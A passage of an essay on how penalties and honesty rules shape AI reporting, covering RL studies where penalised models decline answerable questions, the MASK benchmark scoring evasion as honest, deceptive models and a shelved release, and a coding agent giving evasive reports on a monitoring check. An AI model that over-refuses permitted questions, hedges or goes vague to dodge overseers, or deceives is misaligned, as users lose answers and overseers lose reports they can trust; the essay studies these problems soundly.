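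Penalties reduced answering much more where the model was less accurate. On medical exam questions, Qwen3-1.7B was right half the time without a penalty. It answered 54% of questions at a penalty of 1, 21% at 2 and 7% at 5. At 10 it declined 99.6% of them. A penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to justify an answer, and none of the medical copies was right more than 87% of the time even on the questions it chose to answer, so declining almost every question was the best available policy.

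Milder penalties also did less damage in another study. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for abstaining over a range that Mohamadi and colleagues calculate is equivalent to penalties of up to about 1.9. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. The same legal penalty could therefore leave a strong model still answering most questions while a weak one answers almost none.

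### Questions the model could have answered

A developer would like the model to decline only the questions it would have got wrong. To test this, Mohamadi and colleagues took the MATH problems that each penalised copy usually declined and looked at how the copy with no penalty had done on them. At a penalty of 1 there were 154 such problems, and the unpenalised copy got 34% of them right, against 88% overall, so the declined problems were the difficult ones. At a penalty of 10 there were 878, and the unpenalised copy got 75% of them right.

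Declining the 878 problems was still the better choice under the scoring rule, because answering them all would have gained, on average, about 0.75 points per problem from correct answers and lost about 2.5 from wrong ones. But someone who took "I don't know" to mean that the model didn't know the answer would have been wrong about three times in four.

The reasons the models gave for abstaining don't reveal much about whether they could have solved the puzzle. Mohamadi and colleagues sorted 44 abstentions on the logic puzzles by the explanation in the model's working. In 59% the model cited time or effort, for example "This is taking too long". In 23% it said the problem was too hard, in 14% it had run into a contradiction, and in 5% it cited the number of cases to check. The explanations were similar whether or not a less penalised copy could usually solve the puzzle. On one puzzle, the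 unpenalised copy was right in every attempt, while the copy with a penalty of 10 declined 72% of the time. In one attempt, the penalised copy followed the same reasoning as the unpenalised copy until one step before the solution, then gave up.

Some of the lost answers can be recovered by asking again, because a language model's output varies between attempts. The researchers put each puzzle to the copy with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at the first definite answer, and its correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. They also passed each declined MATH problem to successively less cautious copies, ending with the unpenalised one. This chain got 90% of problems right with an average of 1.58 queries, but 10% of its answers were wrong, nearly as many as with no penalty. An engineer who keeps pressing a cautious agent for an answer will get one, but will also get some of the errors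 that the penalty had removed.

### How a model stops answering altogether

The confidence threshold explains the silence on medical questions, but not the silence on logic puzzles at a penalty of 20. At that penalty, a model gains from answering if it is more than 95% confident. The copy with a penalty of 10 was right more than 99% of the time on the puzzles it answered, so the copy with a penalty of 20 could still have gained by answering many puzzles. Its silence must come from how training works.

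Bottman and Oblomkov offer an explanation based on GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. For each question, GRPO draws a group of answers from the model, compares each answer's score with the group's average, and makes the above-average answers more likely. With the rewards from the previous section, r for a correct answer and b for "I don't know", a model that is right with probability p earns pr on average by trying. If pr is larger than b, attempts tend to beat the group's average and become more common. If it is smaller, "I don't know" does. Attempts should therefore survive training when

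$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Here p is the model's success rate over the whole training set, whereas Chow's rule applies to one question at a time. In terms of the error penalty λ, the condition is λ < p/(1 − p).

The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with grade-school maths problems. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered, which puts the critical penalty at 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at several penalties and then gave it 500 new problems:

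- At a quarter of the critical penalty, the model declined 1 to 3% of the problems, about as many as before training.
- At 0.8 times the critical penalty, it declined 3%.
- At 1.25 times, where the formula predicts silence, it still answered 94%.
- At 4 times, it declined at least 99% in both runs, including every problem that the original model had solved in eight attempts out of eight.

*Honesty Is a Race* takes its title from whether a model becomes accurate enough before it gives up answering. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, answering requires 75% accuracy, and the model passed that level within 40 steps of training. At 4 times, it needed 90% but reached only 77 to 80% before it stopped trying to answer, and so got no more practice. The gap between the two penalties is narrow, and a developer can't be sure in advance whether a given model will keep answering or stop.

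Mohamadi and colleagues saw something similar. Their copy trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of even the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300. The copy trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest that the same kind of race produced both outcomes, though they did not rerun the puzzle experiment.

In the grade-school runs, the model's decision to answer also depended little on the individual question. At low penalties it still answered most of the problems it should have skipped, and at the highest penalty it skipped problems it always solved. The calculations in the previous section assumed that an agent applies the threshold to each report separately, but the behavior in these runs looked closer to answering everything or nothing.

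Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that a switch of this kind can get stuck. They represent the model's inclination to answer as a number v and its probability of answering as σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which runs from 0 to 1. For a question that the model would get right with probability q, the training signal on v is

$$\sigma(v)\,[1-\sigma(v)]\,\times\,[(1+\lambda)q-\lambda]$$

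The second bracket is the average score for answering, which is positive only above the confidence threshold. If the model kept a separate v for every question, it would learn to answer those above the threshold and decline the rest. But a model uses the same parameters for all questions, so when answering everything would lose points on average, the questions it should decline also lower v for the ones it should answer. As v falls, the first part of the formula shrinks too, from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time and about 0.0001 when it answers one question in ten thousand. The training signal that would raise v again for the questions it should answer then almost disappears.

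Developers usually add a safeguard that pulls a model back towards its starting behaviour, but Che and colleagues show that the pull of the standard version weakens by exactly the same factor. Meanwhile, the training score rises from a negative number towards zero, which is the score for not answering. A developer who watches only that score therefore sees steady improvement while the model answers less and less.

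When the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way, within ten training steps it stopped answering questions that it could demonstrably still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model started answering again late in training. The proof covers a simplified class of models, and the researchers say that an ordinary language model falls outside some of its assumptions. It therefore identifies a mechanism but does not establish that large models will stop answering.

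Che and colleagues also found that the size of the penalty can stop affecting training. Standard GRPO divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. Once the model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one attempt, a wrong answer gets the same weight whether it lost 1 point or 50. The model then trains as if λ were 1. A legislator who set the fine to match the harm would therefore have no guarantee that training reflected its size.

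There are at least two ways around the collapse. Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question and state a confidence c, and that the developer apply the threshold afterwards. They reward c with the Brier score, 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability q of being right, the slope of the average reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), so the best c is exactly q and the incentive to move towards it remains until c reaches it. In their tests this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a similar confidence-reporting model did worse on MATH than their own directly penalised models. At a penalty of 10, it answered 43% of problems correctly, against 63% for the penalised model, with about the same number of errors.

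The other way is to change the order of training. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model on a logical deduction task under rewards that favoured honest attempts, then switched to harsher terms. The model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When the same model faced the harsher terms from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered. A developer with time to make its model accurate before applying a penalty as large as a legal one would lose less coverage than one that had to apply it at once.

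### Telling a model about the penalty

Unlike the trained models, the 11 leading models that Mohamadi and colleagues only told about a penalty did not decline any of 1,273 medical questions, at any penalty up to 100. DeepSeek-V3, told that a wrong answer to a salary problem would lose it 5 points, wrote in its working that "I don't know" was the safest reply, but then gave a wrong figure.

The one exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o declined 4.91% of them with no stated penalty and 20.76% when the penalty for an error was 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Even so, with a 100-point penalty a model should answer only when it is 99% sure, and no model in the study answered more than about three-quarters of those questions correctly.

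Newer models responded somewhat more in one of two studies. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with penalties from 0.1 to 100. The models almost never abstained, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. They also stated their confidence, and every model scored better on that exam when the researchers replaced its decisions about whether to answer with a threshold applied to its stated confidence. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability but didn't act on it.

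Kalai and colleagues got a clearer response from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 short factual questions and stated the confidence threshold with each one. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, each would have scored better by declining every question. Their developers have since replaced all four models. I expect the trend to continue in newer ones, but neither study includes a current model.

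The wording of the instructions can affect abstention far more than the size of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

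Moon's result suggests that a developer worried about fines could make a model nearly silent by adding one sentence to its standing instructions, with no training. This would not give the developer fine control, though. The models tested had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and got only 35 to 61% of the questions right when they had to answer, so a frontier model may not react as sharply to one such sentence.

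### When a program can check only one of the answers

In the experiments so far, a program could mark every answer right or wrong. But an overseer often asks questions where only one of the possible answers can be proved. If the coding agent says its change disabled the monitoring check, it can prove this by copying a file and showing that no alarm sounds. If it says the check still works, a successful test supports the statement but can't rule out a case the test missed.

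Bottman and Oblomkov built this imbalance into an experiment on code. A model reads a short Python function and a description of what it should do, then replies that the function is correct or that it has a bug. If it reports a bug, it must supply an input on which the function fails. A program can confirm the failing input, but no test can confirm that a function is correct. The reward therefore gave 0.3 points whenever the model called a function correct, whether or not it was, and r points for a confirmed bug. The same condition applies, with b = 0.3 and p = the model's success rate at finding failing inputs.

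Researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on functions, half of which contained a planted bug. Before this training, the models flagged about 65% of the buggy functions.

| Value of pr/b | Buggy functions flagged (Qwen, Phi) | Correct functions called correct (Qwen, Phi) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66%, 65% | 80%, 74% |
| 0.95 | 0%, 3% | 100%, 100% |
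| 2 | 74%, 66% | 79%, 78% |
| 3 | 93%, 87% | 45%, 52% |

When the reward for reporting bugs was slightly too low, both models called nearly everything correct, which would give an overseer blanket assurance. When the reward was three times the break-even amount, the models found most of the bugs but also called about half of the correct functions buggy, even though they got no reward for those false alarms. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to training updates that make the verdict "buggy" more likely on sound programs as well as faulty ones. They estimated from the models' parameters that the damage would begin at a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the results at 2 and 3. Each row of the table after the first rests on one run per model.

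A rule with very heavy penalties for missed dangers might similarly push an agent to report after every change that the monitoring check could be broken. The engineer would then learn as little from the warnings as from silence.

The training changed what the models reported much more than what they had worked out. On the logical deduction task, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, before the reward training. They then applied it unchanged to ten models that had stopped giving honest verdicts. Given one instance of each kind, the probe still ranked the two correctly 92 to 99% of the time. An overseer with access to a model's internals might therefore recover part of what its reports leave out. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the researchers note that they have not tested open-ended tasks.

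### Pressure to keep answering

Developers also have strong reasons to train models that answer. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the set of factual questions used above. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the figure that developers usually publish.

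Kalai and colleagues also added a safeguard to the four commercial models they tested that made each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in every model, so a company competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated how errors would count, the models with the safeguard scored higher than those without it at every penalty. Kalai and colleagues observe that OpenAI's published guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without saying by how much. That ranking is compatible with almost any value of λ.

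Training on human ratings adds to the pressure to answer because it can treat abstention as unhelpful, as Mohamadi and colleagues point out. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Song and colleagues in which reinforcement learning made models less likely to refuse unanswerable maths problems.

A strict rule would add a penalty to this mixture, and a model may not learn to respond to that penalty separately from the rest. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH and varied the penalty between 0 and 10 from question to question, stating it in each one. The model's abstention rate ranged over 8 percentage points, compared with about 34 across separately trained copies, so it had not learned to follow the stated penalty fully. It behaved much like a model trained at the average penalty of 3.6.

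Suppose a developer trains its agent on a mixture in which one question in ten concerns safety reports and carries a penalty of 49 for a wrong answer, while the rest carry none. A model that learned only the average would behave as if the penalty were 4.9 on every question, so its confidence threshold for answering would be 83% instead of the 98% that safety questions require. It would answer too many safety questions for the regulator and decline too many of the customers' other questions. The newer method that lets a model follow a stated threshold might prevent this, but a developer without it would have to choose between satisfying the regulator and satisfying its customers.

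The researchers chose the penalties in all of these experiments, and no company faced a law. A company that did could respond in ways that training runs don't capture, such as spending more on accuracy, keeping a model away from regulated uses or paying the occasional fine.

Companies already face consequences when tests find deception. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. No statute required OpenAI to shelve the release. A developer in the same position can fix the model or train it to say less in the situations the tests cover, but the second option works only if evasive answers pass the tests.

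## Is a vague or evasive answer itself a breach?

Whether a vague or evasive answer is a breach depends on which of the three tests a rule uses. The truth and honesty tests apply only to what a system states, so a model that avoids a question nearly always passes them. An evasive answer can fail the effect test, but only if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, which an adjudicator would struggle to prove.

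Suppose the coding agent is 99% confident that the monitoring check still runs, and its evidence justifies that confidence, but it gives the engineer a guarded reply anyway. The table shows when each kind of reply would be a breach.

| Reply | Truth test | Honesty test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or refusal | No | No | If the engineer wrongly takes it as a bad sign |
| Hedge | Only if the agent misstates its own confidence | Only if the agent misstates its own confidence | If it lowers the engineer's justified confidence |
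| Blanket caveat | No | No | Rarely, since regular readers learn to ignore it |
| Vague statement | No | No | If the engineer fills the gap with the wrong answer |

A hedge can fail the truth and honesty tests if it includes a claim about the agent itself. If an agent that has evidence says "I have no evidence either way", the statement is false and the agent doesn't believe it. But careful wording can avoid this. "I am not certain" is literally true at any confidence below 100%, and "the check may still run" commits the agent to almost nothing. Evans and colleagues accept that, under their own standard, less confident wording always makes a statement less likely to count as a negligent falsehood.

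### How honesty benchmarks score an evasive model

A developer who wants to know whether a model is honest will probably look at its benchmark scores, but one widely used benchmark, MASK, does not penalise evasion. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) was designed to distinguish lying from being wrong. Each of its 1,500 scenarios is built around one checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A "pressure prompt" then gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for instance by asking for a press statement that the truth would undermine.

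The researchers also ask the model about the proposition three times without any pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief. Another AI model then reads the reply to the pressure prompt and records which answer, if any, it commits to. A reply that contradicts the belief is a lie. Wording such as "some people say" commits to nothing, so the researchers record the reply as evasive. The score is

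$$\text{honesty score} = 1 - P(\text{lie})$$

where P(lie) is the share of scenarios in which the model lies. A model that tells the truth in 70 scenarios out of 100 and lies in 30 scores 70%. A model that tells the truth in 10, lies in 5 and evades in 85 scores 95%, and one that always evades scores 100%.

The published results, which cover models from early 2025, show this effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest listed lie rate, 26.6%, which gave it a score of 73.4%. Yet none of the models shown answered honestly in more than 46% of scenarios, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded the question or held no consistent belief in at least 27% of scenarios. Ren and colleagues also told two older models, from Meta's Llama 2 family, to be honest and truthful, which raised their scores by 12.2 and 8.8 points. Because the score treats honest answers and evasions alike, the gains could come from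 more of either.

TruthfulQA, which is older than MASK, faced the same problem. Lin, Hilton and Evans published it in 2022 to test whether models repeat popular misconceptions, and it counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer. They therefore also scored answers for informativeness, and reported how often a model's answers were both truthful and informative. A model that always declined to answer would get a perfect score on truthfulness and zero on the combined measure.

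Not all developers define the MASK score the same way. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a coding model from Meta, defines it as the proportion of honest responses, so evasions count against the model and one that always evades scores 0%. Meta's model scored about 45% and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 88.3%. A regulator who set a minimum MASK score would have to specify the formula, because an evasive model would do badly under this definition and well under the other.

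A reply that MASK labels honest can still mislead. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), models often respond to MASK's scenarios by lying about something other than the proposition it checks, or by deceiving in another way. When a second AI model read the full transcripts, it frequently found lies in replies that MASK had labelled honest. The paper considers this less of a problem for comparing models, because the differences between them would probably still show. It matters more to an adjudicator deciding whether a particular reply was a breach.

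A high score is also weak evidence of whether a model can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) ran MASK on 12 models that also played a game in which a hidden imposter tries to fool the other players. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini scored high on MASK but won about as often as the average model when they played the imposter. This check was exploratory, with one data point per model.

At least one developer has made MASK a condition of release. xAI published its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which covers the Grok models, to comply with the Californian law. The framework requires "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". If the dishonesty rate is the share of lies, a model could lie in 49 scenarios out of 100, give evasive answers in the other 51, and still meet this limit.

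xAI also did not treat the MASK results as decisive for every model. An online critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, quotes the company's reasons for releasing a coding model called Grok Code Fast 1. xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general-purpose assistant, so it concluded that the MASK results did not "pose serious concerns". The critique points out that the limit contained no exception for coding models. Coding agents are also among the systems whose reports overseers most need.

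In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect in June, the part on loss of control lists behavioural evaluations, simulated deployments and monitoring after release, but it names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model that evaded every question would pass.

### What people do when they can be vague

A rule that punishes lies but not vagueness gives a speaker a reason to be vague instead of lying. Experiments with people show this happening. In *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) had pairs of students at Tilburg University play a game about a joint project. Only one player, the leader, knew whether the project was worthless, moderately valuable or highly valuable. The leader decided whether to contribute and sent a message about the project's value. The other player,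 the follower, saw the leader's decision and message, then decided whether to contribute.

Leaders had a reason to hide a moderate value. If both players contributed, each earned 90 points, compared with 40 if neither did. But a follower who knew the value was moderate could earn 100 points by letting the leader contribute alone, which left the leader with 30. So the leader did best if the follower believed the value was high.

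In one version of the game, the leader had to name a single value. In another, the leader could also name several values or send a blank message. Thirty-two students played each version for 21 rounds. The table shows the messages leaders sent when the value was moderate.

| Message | Single values only | Vague messages allowed |
|---|---|---|
| The true value | 28% | 28% |
| A false single value | 72% | 32% |
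| Several values or a blank | not available | 40% |

Leaders lied less than half as often when they could be vague, but they were no more likely to state the true value. The vague messages took the place of lies. (A few may have been false themselves, if they left out the true value.)

Followers could have inferred that a vague message usually meant a lower value, because leaders whose project was highly valuable said so outright more than 75% of the time. Yet when the leader contributed, 87% of followers also contributed after "high", 79% after a blank message and 71% after "moderate or high". These differences were not statistically significant.

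Followers also responded less to exact messages when vague ones were available. When a leader contributed and admitted that the value was moderate, 33% of followers contributed if leaders could name only single values, compared with 74% if leaders could also send vague messages. The experiment had only four independent groups of players per version, so these comparisons are limited evidence. Still, they suggest that vague reports might make an overseer pay less attention to clear ones.

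In a later experiment, people lied less when they could be vague, but their reports did not become more accurate. Sun and Papadokonstantaki (2023), in *Lying Aversion and Vague Communication*, asked 231 students to draw a random number from 1 to 10 and report it, and paid them half the reported number in dollars. The task is modelled on experiments in which people report a die roll. Each student did it twice, once reporting a single number and once with the option of reporting several. If a student reported several, a computer picked one at random to determine the payment.

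For 97 of the students, the researchers could see the true numbers but not who had drawn them. In this group, 43.3% lied when they had to report a single number and 30.9% lied when they could report several. Of the 16 students who stopped lying when they could be vague, 15 had claimed a 10 when they had to be precise.

But students who were truthful in both tasks began giving vague reports that made their draws seem higher. Someone who drew a 4 could truthfully report "4 or 10", which pays as much on average as a 7. If a vague report counts as the average of the numbers in it, these students overstated their draws by about 2, although they had reported them exactly in the other task. Among the 93 students who were truthful both times, lied both times or stopped lying, the average overstatement rose from about 2.4 to 2.8, even though an adjudicator who counted only lies would have recorded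 an improvement.

Students were also vaguer when the experimenter could identify them. About 75% of identifiable students gave a vague report, compared with about half of anonymous students, and the identifiable students' reports listed more numbers. Sun and Papadokonstantaki suggest that people avoid the most obvious forms of vagueness when others might judge them for it.

These students gave up money to avoid lying, which suggests that lying bothered them. An AI model may have no such reluctance, but a penalty that applies only to false statements would give it a similar reason to prefer vague ones. Training would reward vague replies whenever they scored better than lies or risky claims, even if the developer did not intend this.

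### Banning vagueness

A rule-maker could instead treat vagueness as a breach, so that a system must give either an exact answer or none. In *Spin Doctors*, Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021) tested a ban on vagueness with 158 participants in Munich. In each of 15 rounds, a sender saw a number from 0 to 5 and earned more if the receiver guessed high, while the receiver earned more for an accurate guess. Senders could not lie. In the flexible version, the sender could disclose any range that contained the number. In the precise version, the sender had to disclose the exact number or nothing.

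The researchers expected two types of receiver. Suppose the sender has a 2 and discloses "2 to 5". A sophisticated receiver guesses 2, because a sender with a higher number would have named a narrower range. A naive receiver guesses the middle, 3.5. Under a ban on ranges, the same sender might stay silent. A naive receiver would then guess 2.5, the average of the possible numbers, which is closer to the truth than 3.5. A sophisticated receiver would guess lower than 2.5 but could no longer work out the exact number.

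The ban therefore helps naive receivers and can hurt sophisticated ones. Let γ be the share of receivers who are naive. When senders can use ranges, the average squared error of the guesses is

$$\frac{55\gamma}{24}$$

Under the ban, if γ is between 1/4 and 2/3, it is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma}{3}+\frac{1}{12}$$

About 43% of the receivers in the experiment were naive, so the predicted error is about 0.99 when ranges are allowed and at most 0.66 when they are banned. Deversi and colleagues prove that banning ranges reduces the average error whatever the share of naive receivers.

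The experiment supported this only in part. Senders disclosed something 75% of the time when they could use ranges and 51.5% when they could not. Under the ban, receivers' guesses were on average 0.061 closer to the truth on the scale from 0 to 5, a difference far too small to be statistically significant. Naive receivers improved by a statistically significant 0.252, while sophisticated receivers did worse by 0.140, which was not significant.

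The overall improvement became significant, at 0.159, when the researchers counted only the 70% of exchanges in which the sender behaved as the theory predicts. They argue that these exchanges better represent companies, which have more experience and more at stake. They attribute the weak overall result largely to a few senders who drew a 5 and did not disclose it, nearly all of them under the ban. But they tested this explanation after the fact, so the evidence that a ban helps naive readers is firmer than the evidence that it helps readers on average.

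Practice made receivers less naive. In the flexible version, their average guess was 32% of the way up the disclosed range in the first five rounds and 19% in the last five. An engineer who reads hundreds of reports from the same agent, and sometimes learns the truth, may also come to treat a vague reply as bad news. For that engineer, a ban would mostly reduce the number of reports. A member of the public who sees only one report has no such practice and is likely to gain more from a ban.

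These senders always knew the exact number, so every range was a choice to withhold something. But an AI system with mixed evidence may give a range because that is all it knows. Deversi and colleagues point out that if vague language expresses real uncertainty, forcing people to be precise would make their audience too confident.

A rule against vagueness is easier to enforce than a rule against silence in one respect, because a regulator can see that a report is vague but cannot easily tell whether a silent company is hiding something or has nothing to tell. American courts have drawn a similar line for defendants. In 1942, Judge Hand wrote that the right against self-incrimination allows a defendant to suppress the truth but is not "a privilege to garble it". Most US courts hold that defendants who choose to testify can be questioned on everything relevant to the trial. An AI system under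 an equivalent rule could still avoid a breach by not answering.

### When doubt deceives

The effect test is the widest of the three because it also covers misleading truths and feigned doubt. Tarsney applies it to one question at a time, counting a statement as deceptive if it tends to move the listener's belief about that question further from the one they would endorse if fully informed.

Suppose the engineer begins 80% confident that the monitoring check runs, and would be 97% confident after seeing all the evidence. The agent replies that it is unsure, and the engineer's confidence drops to 60%. The gap between the engineer's confidence and what the evidence justifies has grown from 17 points to 37, so the reply is deceptive even if it is literally true. If the evidence justified only 85% confidence, a flat "yes" that raised the engineer to 99% would also be deceptive, because it would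 widen the gap from 5 points to 14. The right answer would be a hedge that brought the engineer to 85%.

A hedged answer can therefore still be deceptive. But under this definition, a reply is deceptive only if it moves the listener's belief away from the truth. If "the change affected some monitoring components" leaves the engineer's belief at 80%, the reply is not deceptive, although the agent could have said much more.

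Silence works similarly. Tarsney counts any linguistic output as a statement, which includes "I cannot comment" but arguably not an empty reply. An empty reply can still change beliefs. If an agent has confirmed that monitoring works after each of 200 changes and reports nothing after the next one, the engineer will suspect a fault, and will have been misled if there is none. An agent that never comments on monitoring gives no such signal, because it is silent whether monitoring works or not. Government agencies use the same method when they neither confirm nor deny a story, whether or not it is true. Even the widest test would therefore catch selective silence but not constant silence.

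Regular hedging also stops deceiving people who see it often. If reports marked "low confidence" turn out to be right 80% of the time, an experienced engineer will treat them as 80% likely to be right, while a new colleague may dismiss them. Some readers may never see the hedge, because they use software that shortens reports and removes routine caveats. To apply the effect test, an adjudicator would have to find out what a particular person read and how they understood it.

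Proving that doubt is feigned is harder still, since it requires evidence of the system's real confidence. There are a few ways to look for it:

- **Checking many reports.** If 198 of 200 reports marked "not certain" prove correct, the wording is too weak. But somebody has to verify 200 reports, which is the work that the reports were supposed to save. The result also doesn't show whether the agent hid its confidence or underestimated it, a difference that matters under the honesty test.
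- **Asking again without pressure, as in MASK.** This works if the model hedges only when it has a reason to. A model that has learned to hedge about monitoring in every setting would give no clear answer to the neutral question either. Ren and colleagues would record it as having no belief, and would not count its reply as a lie.
- **Reading the model's internal activity.** Bottman and Oblomkov's probe could still tell sound cases from unsound ones in small models that had stopped reporting the difference. A developer could try this on its own model, but an outside auditor or treaty inspector may not have the access.

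Tarsney's definition has a further gap when the subject is the AI system itself. The information the listener would need to see is whatever is available to humanity as a whole, mainly public records. Those records don't include an agent's confidence in its own work or a company's internal files. Taken literally, the definition would let an agent conceal something only it knew, because an engineer would not have learned it from the records either. A rule on reports to overseers would have to count the system's own evidence as relevant information.

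### Almost every reply misleads somebody

A rule that judges a reply by its effects also has to specify which beliefs count. Suppose the agent truthfully replies, "The check still runs, but it is slower than before." One engineer rightly concludes that the alarm works and wrongly concludes that the agent ran the full set of diagnostics. Another assumes that the slowdown is the only side effect, because the agent mentioned no others. A longer reply might correct both mistakes but cause a third engineer to miss the main point.

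Every reply leaves things out, and readers draw conclusions from the omissions. If leaving a reader with any false belief counted as a breach, nearly every report would be a breach. An agent could cause fewer false beliefs by learning a lot about each reader, but the same knowledge would help a deceptive agent mislead that reader without being caught.

The rule therefore has to specify which questions it covers. The Beijing red line covers only misunderstandings about the dangers in the other four red lines, so the false impression about diagnostics would matter only if it led designers to misjudge one of those dangers. Reif's "Do not deceive" doesn't specify any questions, so an adjudicator would have to choose them afterwards.

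Tarsney recommends separate AI systems that flag misleading statements and add context, rather than punishment for every statement that meets the definition. Tarsney would also require AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and prompt that produced it. These measures give readers more information and leave the original speaker free to be vague. The alternative of testing each model directly would mean comparing people's beliefs before they read its output, after they read it, and after they had studied the question properly. That would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model, and developers can easily produce many variants of each one.

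If a strict rule did attach heavy penalties to the effect test, even statements known to be true could become too risky to make, because adjudicators might be wrong about what one reader inferred from them. The developer could avoid most of that risk by training the agent to give the same refusal to every question about monitoring.

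## What did fear of lawsuits do to doctors?

American doctors have worked for decades under the threat of malpractice suits, in which patients claim that careless treatment injured them. Researchers have measured how this threat changes what doctors do and, less thoroughly, what they write.

Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* describes defensive medicine as care that departs from sound practice mainly because of worries about liability. It takes two forms. In assurance behaviour, a doctor supplies extra services of little or no medical value, typically scans and referrals to specialists. *Perceptions of Medical Malpractice Liability and Informed Consent Among Hospital Healthcare Workers*, a 2026 paper, also counts excessively detailed notes written "for the file". Relias Media's *Defensive medicine comes at a high cost to doctors* gives the motives for this behaviour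 as preventing bad outcomes, deterring claims and persuading a court that the care met the legal standard. In avoidance behaviour, a doctor turns away complex or litigious patients or stops performing risky procedures.

Avoidance resembles a refusal, since a surgeon who gives up a dangerous operation and a coding agent that won't discuss monitoring both escape blame by not acting. Assurance resembles a blanket caveat, especially when it consists of extra notes. Extra scans fit the comparison less well, because an unnecessary scan occasionally finds a disease, whereas a caveat attached to every report gives the engineer no information about any one of them. An agent that triggered a test alarm before replying would be doing something closer to an extra scan.

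### What doctors report about themselves

In May 2003 David Studdert of the Harvard School of Public Health and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and radiology. They wanted to find out whether turmoil in the malpractice insurance market had led to a wider range of defensive practices, according to Newswise's *Defensive medicine widespread among physicians in specialties at high risk of lawsuits*. Elite Learning's *Pennsylvania Physician Ebook Continuing Education* reports that 93% of the 824 doctors said they practised defensive medicine. It also cites surveys in which 91% of 2,416 physicians and 96% of 1,214 orthopaedic surgeons said so. In all three surveys, assurance, such as ordering extra tests, was more common than avoidance, such as turning away high-risk patients.

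These figures probably overstate the problem. The surveys count a doctor who orders one needless scan a year the same as one who orders ten a week, so they show how many doctors practise defensively but not how much of their care is defensive. A doctor may also order a scan for several reasons at once, such as fear of a lawsuit, fear of missing a disease and pressure from the patient, and is more likely to mention the first in a survey about lawsuits. Doctors surveyed during an insurance crisis also had an interest in showing that liability was harming medicine. *Does patient behaviour drive physicians to practice defensive medicine?* (2023) adds that such surveys don't control for differences between patients, or for how a doctor's sense of legal risk varies from case to case.

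The wider literature is divided on how much fear of lawsuits contributes to unnecessary testing. *Why clinicians overtest* reviewed 65 articles, and 34 of them cited fear of litigation as a cause, but several studies concluded that it was not a major reason for ordering tests.

### Patients who cannot sue

A better method is to compare patients who can sue with similar patients who cannot. This is possible in the US military's health system, which insures service members and their families. Under a rule called the Feres doctrine, active-duty service members cannot sue over careless treatment by military doctors at a military hospital, but their dependants can, and so can retirees. Anyone treated at a civilian hospital under contract with the military can also sue.

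| Patient | Treated at a military hospital | Treated at a civilian hospital |
|---|---|---|
| On active duty | Cannot sue | Can sue |
| Dependant or retiree | Can sue | Can sue |

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used this arrangement to estimate what doctors do when they face no liability, based on hospital inpatients between 2003 and 2013. Military hospitals might spend less on all their patients, so the study compared both active-duty patients and dependants across military and civilian hospitals. Suppose a stay costs $10,000 for either group at a civilian hospital, but $9,700 for dependants and $9,200 for active-duty patients at a military one. The $300 saving that both groups share reflects the hospital, and the further $500 for active-duty patients can be attributed to immunity.

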